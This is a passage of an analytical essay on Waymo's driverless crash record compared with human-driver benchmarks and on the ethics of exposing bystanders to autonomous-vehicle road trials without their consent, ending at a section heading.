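Waymo's city service has produced the best evidence so far that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 82 percent. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the company had not expressed its results as avoided crashes before. The headline refers to 841 injuries, but 841 is the number of crashes, and one crash can injure several people.

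### Results by severity and by who gets hurt

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved, inside or outside its car, was allegedly hurt. It counts one as serious if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. If Waymo can't get the police report in time, it marks the severity as unknown, so its count of serious crashes could be slightly low.

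| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| An injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
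| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The first three pairs of counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are rough recalculations of those in Waymo's charts. They assume the human benchmark is exact, so they reflect chance variation but not any error in the benchmark.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear injury crashes and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48 percent. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other studies of the same reports suggest that in most of them, someone else drove into the Waymo car.

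### Building a human benchmark

Nobody records every human crash, so an analyst has to estimate the human rate from police files and traffic surveys. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, describe the method, which matches the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving. In simplified form, the benchmark for injury crashes is

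B = [Σ w × (C / M)] / (1 − u)

C is the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes in one small area, M is the number of miles people drive there, and w is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The last term corrects for u, the share of injury crashes not reported to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate of 32 percent for u, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to 74 percent. Some correction is fair, since drivers report fewer of their crashes than companies do, but the share may vary by city, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no good way to estimate the margin of error.

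Crash rates can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. A typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the American rate for 2022 was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second number is the right comparison. The benchmark of one crash per 500,000 miles that critics used against Tesla appears to count crashes. Correcting it to count vehicles would reduce the ninefold ratio to about five.

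Other mismatches are harder to correct. Human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the human crash rate for the hours its cars drive, even though crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a badly placed Waymo makes a cyclist swerve into another vehicle. Police data don't count such crashes against human drivers either, but the omission means the comparison misses some harm to bystanders.

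Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends most on location. Its injury crash rate is similar across cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90 percent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles mainly because the benchmarks differ.

### An independent check

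In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. They read the accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one if the car had no costly sensors or famous name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree.

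That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own figure. The severity of seven Waymo crashes was unknown, and if all seven caused injuries, the injury crash rate would be about 72 percent lower.

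The study's judgements are independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash accounts. The 64 crashes included one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show much about the risk to the most exposed bystanders. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than for human drivers, with an interval from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher. The evidence for large reductions in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists still comes from Waymo's analysis.

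In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers. The true reduction may be larger. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was about 75 percent, but that figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

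The estimates of injury rates for human drivers differ more. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmarks are 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, almost the same as the 1.33 and 1.73 that Teoh and colleagues found. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 4.56 and theirs is 1.27, partly because their area includes Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but a difference this large in the area where it drives nearly a third of its miles deserves an outside check, and the company publishes the data needed for one.

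### Empty cars

Driverless cars often have nobody inside who could be injured in a crash, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the car was empty in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among crashes above a minimum severity, injuries occurred in 44 percent of driverless crashes with people in the car, 14 percent of those with an empty car, and 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human drivers' crashes.

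Waymo replies, persuasively, that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent. Empty seats also have little effect on the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

It is possible to see how much these doubts could matter by changing the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
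|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Every Waymo crash as likely to injure someone as those with people on board | 72% |
| The human injury rate for San Francisco from Teoh and colleagues | 71% |
| All three changes | 33% |

These calculations are rough, and making all three changes at once is harsher on Waymo than the evidence warrants. Even with all three, Waymo still does better than human drivers. The claim that its cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on these streets is therefore well supported, although the exact figure of 82 percent is unreliable.

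### Average drivers, careful drivers and newer cars

The benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as calling the cars safer "on a limited scale" than drivers with such failings. Including these drivers is right for estimating the effect of replacing an average car with a Waymo, but it sets a low standard for how well a machine ought to drive. In other research, Waymo has used a model of a sober driver with eyes on the hazard, but the model can't produce a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo's published result, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average.

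Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that being safer than humans is still an unacceptable standard, and that crash counts omit blocked bike lanes, obstructed emergency vehicles and added traffic. Added traffic also affects safety. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel its benefit, but that figure is too low. At 18 percent of the human crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace. However, a trip that the passenger would otherwise have made by train, or not made at all, replaces no driving and only adds risk.

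Insurance claims also help account for the age of the cars and who was at fault. Waymo's crash counts include every crash regardless of blame, which avoids arguments over responsibility but includes crashes the company could not have avoided. People bring liability claims against whoever they hold responsible, so these claims come closer to measuring the harm a driver causes.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, first compared claims over 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study covered 25.3 million miles and, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers overall. Compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver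 assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Those newer cars thus had roughly 14 to 20 percent fewer claims than average, which explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

Insurers know how many claims a customer makes but must estimate how far the customer drives. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, warned that this could make the human baseline in the insurance studies inaccurate. They also criticised the first of these studies for combining San Francisco with Phoenix, because driving in the two cities is very different.

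### The early results for Waymo and Cruise

In one of the first comparisons within a single city, Chen and Shladover counted crashes in San Francisco, excluding freeways, for Uber's human drivers in 2020 and for driverless cars between March 2022 and August 2023. Uber's drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 14.1. For Cruise's cars, they gave two figures, 58.6 and 63.9. They considered the samples too small to show whether either company's cars were safer than human drivers.

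Cruise claimed 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Its benchmark came from a study of leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco, which put the human rate at one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. The Cruise rates that Chen and Shladover calculated would be about average by that benchmark, but they are about four times the Uber benchmark. Chen and Shladover suspected that the ride-hail study had counted some crashes twice, but Uber's record may equally have missed minor contacts that Cruise had to report.

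The gap between Waymo and Cruise is harder to explain away, because both had to report under the same rules in the same city.

### What the mileage says about deaths

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about 3 deaths in 271 million miles of human driving. The right unit for a fleet is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, and the human data in Teoh and colleagues' study imply about 6 over that distance. That may be too high a benchmark for Waymo, since nearly half of its crashes in that study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes.

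At least two fatal crashes involved a driverless Waymo in the five areas before July 2026. On January 19, 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco caused a crash at Sixth and Harrison Streets that killed one person and a dog. Arash Law's *One Person, Dog Killed In Speeding-Related Multi-Vehicle Collision Involving Waymo Robotaxi* (2025) cites police as saying that six vehicles were struck. The report NHTSA published lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.

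The other crash happened in Tempe on September 14, 2025. An empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear left corner and fell into the road, according to the report filed with NHTSA. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away. Waymo said the two impacts were less than a second apart, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

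In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports. The crash is not in Waymo's analysis, which covered an earlier period and five other areas.

None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo car started the crash. But excluding these crashes and comparing zero with 3 or 6 would be wrong, because many human drivers in fatal crashes did nothing wrong either. Counting only deaths that the driver caused would lower the human benchmark too, so the comparison would need more miles of driving.

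If human drivers would be expected to have 6 fatal crashes over the same distance, and the two crashes were the only fatal ones in the data, Waymo's rate would be a third of the human rate. The 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 120 percent of the human rate, so chance could explain the difference. If 3 were expected, the interval would extend to 240 percent. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. If its rate stayed at a third of the human rate, the result would become significant at around 400 million miles, which the fleet could reach in early 2027 at its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

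The strong result for serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but we can't assume that deaths fall by the same proportion. Human drivers have about ten serious crashes for each fatal one. Waymo had three crashes in the combined category, and two of them were probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. Those numbers are too small to show whether its serious crashes are unusually deadly.

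As further evidence, Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they can't show deaths that only software would cause, because the simulated crashes all came from human driving.

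### Other companies, cities and software

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. Jang's method compares the mix of crash types instead, so it doesn't need mileage and can include every company. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit. For human-driven vehicles, the two are equally common. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but its interval ran from zero to 0.45. A company could also have a favourable mix and a bad crash rate, if rear-end crashes were a small share of a very large number of crashes.

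Jang describes a less favourable study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which covered 2,100 crashes involving automated and driver-assistance cars. These cars were less likely to crash than human drivers in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. Because the study mixes different systems, it is weak evidence about Waymo, but it does show why Waymo's figures can't be generalised to all automated driving.

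Waymo's crash comparison does not cover everywhere its cars drive. The company offers rides in 14 cities, and Waymo (2025) explains that the comparison leaves out places with too few miles. It includes almost no driving in snow. It also excludes freeways, so it is not evidence for or against California's decision to suspend Waymo's driverless cars on them.

The results also pool every version of the software since driverless service began. The overall reduction has been stable, with Waymo (2026) reporting the same 82 percent for injuries after 220 million miles. But a running total changes slowly, and if the injury crash rate had doubled in the following three months, the reduction would have fallen only to about 79 percent. Waymo says that it approves each new release through its own safety case and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that process.

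### Evidence that arrived after the exposure

Waymo first sent an empty car onto a public street before any of this evidence existed. In 2020 its cars drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix. Its first million driverless miles, across all locations, produced no reported injuries, but average human drivers, at the Phoenix benchmark rate, would have about a one in seven chance of doing the same. The company's first large comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That made a large benefit likely, but the comparison came more than three years after Waymo opened driverless rides to the public.

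The comparison is based on the 183 injury crashes since then, 24 of which involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Human drivers would probably have injured many more people over the same distance, and other road users caused many of these crashes. But the favourable result can't show that the first trials were a reasonable risk given what the company knew at the time. If the cars had been more dangerous than human drivers, the comparison would have revealed it only after more people had been injured.

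## Whether bystanders may be exposed without their consent

Waymo did not need the agreement of the people who shared the streets with its first driverless cars. Critics of such trials argue that a developer tests on public roads because it expects its car to have undiscovered defects, and that the test exposes bystanders to those defects so that the company can gain knowledge and, eventually, profit. The bystanders have not agreed to this and can withdraw only by staying off the streets. Researchers who put people at risk to learn something normally need those people's consent, or at least the approval of an independent ethics board. A permit from a motor vehicle department is neither, so the critics conclude that the trials are wrong.

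*Autonomous Cars as Social Experiment?*, a case study for students from Oxford University Press, describes the cars as an experiment "that few of us have consented to join". Millar and Heppner (2023) compare road trials with vaccines in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*. They argue that even at the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards.

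### Why American research rules do not apply

The Common Rule is the main set of American regulations on research with people. Twenty federal agencies and departments, including the Department of Transportation, require it for research they conduct or fund (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024, *Mutual Benefit*). Companies pay for most road trials themselves, so the rule doesn't apply to those trials.

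Even a federally funded road test would fall under the rule only if it counted as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Goedicke and colleagues think road testing fits this definition. A company could reply that it is only improving its own product and keeps most of what it learns secret, but secrecy would be a poor reason to give the public less protection.

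The rule also protects only "human subjects", meaning people about whom an investigator obtains information, for instance by changing their surroundings. A pedestrian whom the car films while it decides whether to brake might count as one, but one whom the car never detects probably would not, despite being in more danger.

The rule gives bystanders little protection even in studies it covers. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, American regulations set no specific limit on the risk a study may impose on non-participants and do not require their consent. In 2022 a federal advisory committee, SACHRP, considered how far ethics boards should take such people into account. Its paper, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, acknowledges that the risks to them may be significant.

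### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease, because the volunteers can infect other people. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues encountered this problem while serving on an expert panel about a proposed Zika virus trial. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), they found that much of the existing regulation deals poorly with bystanders. Shah says in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* that some kinds of bystander have "scattered protections" but that no systematic way exists to protect them all.

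Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of Shah's co-authors, argues that this gap is hard to justify if volunteers and bystanders matter equally. If anything, bystanders have the stronger claim to protection because, unlike volunteers, they don't hear about the risks and can't refuse them.

*Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that some writers doubt ethics boards should consider outsiders at all, because the regulations do not mention them. Others think researchers have a duty to avoid harming anyone, and so should address any risk to outsiders that they can identify and prevent. That duty would cover a fault the developer already knows about, such as the trouble Uber's software had with jaywalkers. It is less helpful for the unknown defects that a road trial is meant to find.

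*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes two ways to address the risk that infection studies pose to bystanders. Researchers can ask the people at risk, or their community, for consent beforehand, or they can bring the risk close to zero by isolating the volunteers while they are contagious. If they do neither, they can at least monitor the area for infections. A closed track similarly isolates a test car, but developers also need to learn how the car behaves around the public, which they can't do on a closed track.

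### Three principles applied to Tempe

Millar and Heppner propose borrowing three principles from medicine: informed consent, a standard of care, and robust reporting of adverse events. They do not ask for randomised trials or for heavy testing before every release, and they leave open whether the principles should be law, technical standards or good practice. They apply only the standard of care to the Uber crash, but the other two can be applied too.

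Millar and Heppner divide informed consent into four parts. The tester must tell people that they are in an experiment, describe its nature and purpose, explain the foreseeable risks and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. Uber gave Elaine Herzberg none of these. It could have provided the first three, at least roughly, with public notices and signs along its test loop. It could not have offered a real chance to opt out, because residents would have had to avoid a public street. If every resident had to consent, one person could veto any trial in a city, however safe. Millar and Heppner say they do not want overly cumbersome requirements, so they need a weaker standard than individual consent for bystanders.

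The standard of care in medicine is more useful. A researcher who tests a new treatment generally may not withhold an established one unless the evidence suggests that the new one will be at least as good. Millar and Heppner argue that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was the established treatment in Tempe and that Uber withheld it from everyone near the car.

I think switching off the car's AEB for the sake of the trial was a breach. Uber could have answered that many cars on the road in 2018 had no AEB, so pedestrians had no right to expect it, but this car did have it. Uber could also have said that its own system and a safety driver replaced Volvo's. To use the medical exception, however, it would have needed evidence that the replacement protected pedestrians at least as well, which is hard to imagine given how Uber's system delayed and limited emergency braking. Finally, Uber could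 have said that the two systems might interfere with each other, but it solved that problem after the crash.

The normal standard of care for a car also includes an attentive driver, and Uber did little to check that its drivers were attentive. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen wrote that they knew of no company then operating that publicly said it conformed to J3018, SAE International's guidance on road tests.

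The principle is harder to apply to a car built only for driverless use, which has no factory system to leave on. A reasonable substitute would be to require it to brake for pedestrians at least as well as a good new car with an attentive driver. Comparing it with the average car would be too lenient. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early users of a driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than off. Their cars still did much better than the national average because they had other modern safety equipment, so comparing them with that average would have hidden the harm done by the automation.

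According to Millar and Heppner, adverse event reporting could stop a trial when harm reaches an agreed threshold, and published reports could tell people what risks they face. In medicine, a serious adverse reaction is one that kills, disables or threatens life, or leads to or prolongs a hospital stay. A threshold based on deaths would not have helped in Tempe, because there had been no earlier deaths. The useful warnings were that the car had hit a bollard and that Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban. Adverse event reporting for road trials therefore has to cover failures of the car and its supervision even when nobody is hurt.

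### All driving puts others at risk

Ordinary driving also exposes bystanders to a risk of death without their consent, and hardly anyone thinks this makes driving wrong. Human drivers, like self-driving cars under test, have undiscovered defects, such as poor judgement in some situations or an illness without symptoms. If neither fact makes ordinary driving wrong, lack of consent can't by itself make a road trial wrong.

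In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, written soon after the Tempe crash, the consultant Brad Templeton accepts that road trials put the public at risk. He argues that the risk is tolerable if the car and its safety driver together are no more dangerous than an ordinary person in an ordinary car. The trial would then be about as risky as pizza delivery, which people accept for a smaller benefit.

His figures for human drivers include one crash reported to the police every 500,000 miles and one pedestrian death every 600 million miles. He also cites reports that Uber's car needed help from its safety driver every 13 miles and Google's every 80,000. If every missed intervention led to a reported crash, Uber's drivers could miss no more than one in 38,000, and Google's no more than one in six, to match the human rate. Most missed interventions would end harmlessly, so the true requirement is less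 strict, but the comparison shows how much more reliable a safety driver must be when the car is less developed.

This argument only partly answers the objection, because a developer that relies on it has to show that the risk it imposes is ordinary, and it can't do that at the start of a trial. By the formula for a trial without failures, the car would have to drive 1.8 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills pedestrians no more often than human drivers do. Templeton admits that the combined safety of car and driver is not simple to measure, and accepts that a project that gets its numbers seriously wrong may be creating an unacceptable risk.

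Ordinary driving is also easier to justify because most people who bear its risks also benefit from it, by driving, riding or receiving deliveries. A test car that is only collecting data gives no immediate benefit to the people it passes.

One objection is that research ethics is the wrong model for these trials, since a city can try out a new junction layout without asking every pedestrian for consent, even though the layout may turn out to be dangerous. This is a fair point about individual consent, but residents can complain to the city and vote its leaders out, and they have no such power over a private company. Independent review therefore matters more for the company's trial than for the city's.

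### Learner drivers

Learner drivers are a closer comparison than pizza delivery, because they are on the road to improve. Templeton describes how a teenager soon stops learning much in a car park and has to move on to real roads. The instructor, who often has a second brake pedal, does much the same job as a safety driver. We accept this risk even though each lesson improves only one driver, while a lesson from a test car can improve every car in the fleet. Nidhi Kalra of RAND, who co-wrote the study of how many miles would prove a car safe, has made the same comparison, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

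Templeton points out that the comparison with learner drivers fails partly because people learn fast and start out much better than software at perceiving and judging what is around them. A test programme also lasts far longer than a course of lessons, so its supervisors have more time to become complacent. And developers have billions of dollars to spend, so they can afford a safer way to learn if one exists.

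In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Its roads might be much more dangerous than today's. Young drivers are tolerable partly because there are few of them, they mature within a few years, and more experienced drivers compensate for their mistakes.

Koopman's example concerns a large fleet, so it does not count against a small supervised trial. The comparison with learner drivers seems sound for such a trial, provided that the supervisor is as alert as a driving instructor. It does not support driverless testing, because learners are not allowed to practise alone to find out whether they are ready.

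### The lives lost while waiting

The most ambitious defence of early exposure is that delay also kills people. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars will eventually prevent most such deaths, each year of delay means more people die, although nobody can name them. Zipper (2026), who is sceptical, describes a current version of the argument, that regulations delaying the cars' deployment are in effect killing people.

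Kalra and her colleague David Groves tried to put numbers on this. Their report, RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, compares two policies. One allows the cars on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In simplified form, their model calculates the deaths in a year as

deaths = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

M is the total distance people travel by car, s is the share of that distance travelled in self-driving cars, h is the death rate for other cars, and a is the death rate for self-driving cars. All four can change from year to year. The model's user chooses how fast self-driving cars spread and improve, how much extra travel they cause, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then compares the result with a future without self-driving cars.

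RAND describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release future, the cars are about 90 percent safer than today's human drivers by 2035. The two futures differ by 520,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 futures. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths and at best came out about even.

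The first cars contribute little to this total. If 5 percent of driving were in cars 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 185 of 37,000 deaths a year. If 60 percent were in cars 90 percent safer, they would prevent about 20,000. The argument for early release therefore depends mostly on the assumption that it makes self-driving cars improve or spread sooner.

That assumption is open to doubt. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, though their main report considered it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread use. But Waymo's cars already had injury crashes far less often than human drivers when they made up a negligible share of American traffic. This result does not refute the model, because it covers injuries on selected city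 streets, not deaths on all roads, but it suggests that a small fleet can become much safer than human drivers before a company deploys large numbers of cars.

(Kalra's husband was a co-founder and the president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when RAND published the work. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced it.)

More importantly for the consent argument, the model is about selling cars that are already safer than human drivers, while a trial involves cars whose safety nobody knows yet. The same reasoning can be applied to trials, but it would then justify almost any of them. Over 100 million miles, a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would be involved in about 10 more deaths than human drivers would. If the trial made a technology that saves 20,000 lives a year available one day sooner, it would save about 55 people. The same reasoning would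 also justify many medical experiments on unwilling people, and medicine requires consent partly to rule those out.

### Uncertain benefits and shifted risks

In the round-table discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the law professor William Widen describes a company that might deploy cars less safe than human drivers in the hope that they will improve. He calls this reasoning "losses now, gains later" and says it looks a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs.

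The harms are deaths and injuries, while the benefits depend on the technology working. *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes on Reckless Autonomous Vehicle* (Streetsblog SF, 2023) quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, calling the benefits "speculative". Waymo's record since then makes that description hard to apply to its own cars. But its success also weakens the argument for risky trials by other companies. When no company had a safe car, stopping a trial might have delayed the technology for everyone. Now that one company has a much safer car, stopping a rival's dangerous trial leads to fewer deaths from delay, although competition might still make the cars cheaper and more widespread.

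A risky trial can also cause the delay its defenders fear. Kalra warns that a backlash after a crash could bring the industry to a halt, even if the car involved was relatively safe. She thinks self-driving cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

Koopman and Widen object that, in practice, nobody can measure the net effect on deaths during the first years of a deployment. Under a rule that allows release at 10 percent safer, Kalra and Paddock's method gives about 51 billion miles to confirm that improvement in the death rate with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power. Waymo would need some 250 years to drive that far at its recent pace. Confirming the same improvement in the injury rate would take about 720 million miles, but would help settle the question only if injuries predict deaths. A faulty software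 update or a large power cut could also cause many severe crashes at once, which a forecast that assumes crashes are independent would miss.

Even if everyone knew that total deaths would fall, some people could still be worse off. Suppose human drivers kill 80 people inside vehicles and 20 pedestrians each year, while self-driving cars would kill no one inside but 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but 40 more pedestrians would die. Koopman discusses a similar case and asks how the pedestrians would feel, especially if they are too poor to ride in the cars.

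Koopman and Widen call shifting risk from one group of road users to another "risk transfer", and they want developers to minimise or eliminate it even if this somewhat reduces the total benefit. They cite a European Commission report that says no category of road user should face a higher risk than before. They also describe a transfer over time, in which people on the road today bear extra risk so that people in the future will be safer. Every trial that is more dangerous than ordinary driving transfers risk in this second way.

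Waymo's own figures show large reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, so its cars do not seem to have shifted risk onto them. But a developer can't rely on that result for a different car, and it can't know at the start of a trial who will be hurt, which is a good reason to measure the risk to pedestrians separately from the beginning. Koopman would let a car onto the road if it is at least as safe as human drivers overall and meets other conditions, such as not increasing the risk to any identifiable group.

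A good average safety record also does not excuse a particular failure. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a self-driving car runs a red light and kills someone, they would judge its driving by the same standard of negligence as a human driver's and hold the manufacturer responsible.

### What could stand in for consent

No developer can ask every bystander for consent, and the cheapest alternative is public notice. A company can mark its cars and publish its routes and hours, so that people at least know about the trial. Someone who objects might then avoid cars that run on a single loop, but not a fleet that covers a whole city. Notice can also be unfair if companies use it to suggest that people who stayed on the street accepted the risk.

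Local approval lets a community refuse a trial even though an individual can't. Goedicke and colleagues compare it with studies that test emergency treatments on unconscious patients. Federal rules allow some of these studies without individual consent. An ethics board must approve each one, and the researchers must consult the community beforehand and publish the results. But the study must also offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, which a pedestrian near a test car does not have.

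People who mostly drive may also outvote people who mostly walk and so shift risk onto them, which the result of the vote would not show. Koopman and Widen ask whether developers should test prototypes in historically disadvantaged areas at all, since injured residents there are likely to receive less compensation. They also ask whether a higher level of government should be able to stop a city from keeping test cars out of places such as active school zones. People who live near a hazard usually know it best, which is a good reason to give them a say over such places.

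A limit on risk protects bystanders more than notice or a vote does, because it reduces their chance of being hit. If California's test cars had the same death rate as human drivers, they would be involved in about one death per decade, which most people would probably accept for a useful technology. Ten times that rate, or about one death a year, would be much harder to defend. Since a developer can't demonstrate its death rate in advance, the limit has to be based on things that can be checked: low speeds, working emergency brakes, evidence that safety drivers catch failures, and a cap on the number of cars. Pedestrians and cyclists should have their own limit, so that lower risk to passengers can't offset higher risk to them.

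Compensation makes the company that gains from a trial pay for the harm it does. Ordinary liability claims can be slow and often depend on proving fault, which is difficult when the evidence is in the company's software. A fund that paid anyone injured in a collision with a test car, whoever was to blame, would be fairer to people who never chose to take part. Paying the same sum for similar injuries, whatever the victim earns, would remove any financial advantage in testing where people earn less. But compensation comes after the harm and does nothing for someone who has died. It would be a poor substitute for preventing harm if a company could treat the payments as a fee for continuing a dangerous trial.

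Goedicke and colleagues argue from the three principles of the Belmont Report, the basis of the Common Rule, that companies should have to share safety data. Respect for persons normally requires consent, and a public authority can give properly informed consent on a community's behalf only if it has the data. Beneficence requires keeping harm low and benefits high. A situation that is dangerous for one company's car is dangerous for another's, so a company that keeps it secret exposes people to the same danger again. Justice requires burdens and benefits to be divided fairly, but in a road trial the public bears the risk while the company gets most of the knowledge.

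One proposal would require companies to share detailed information about their test driving through a trusted organisation, especially about crashes, near-crashes and disengagements. American aviation already has a programme for pooling safety information, and makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to a public database. One of Google's cars encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom. Engineers would be unlikely to think of simulating that, but if the car's recording were shared, every developer could.

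Companies will object that much of their spending went on collecting the data, and that rivals would benefit without sharing the expense. This is a real cost, but the companies collected the data on public streets at some risk to other people. Privacy is a more serious problem, because the recordings show bystanders who did not agree to be filmed either. The organisation that holds the recordings would have to remove faces and number plates or limit who can see the footage.

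Data sharing is the only one of these measures that gives bystanders something in return when nothing goes wrong. It can protect people from a defect after someone else has encountered it, but the first person to encounter it depends on the limit on risk and the safeguards that the developer keeps switched on. A city that can't get everything it wants should therefore insist on those two protections before it negotiates over notices or data.

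## Who decides whether a trial may go ahead

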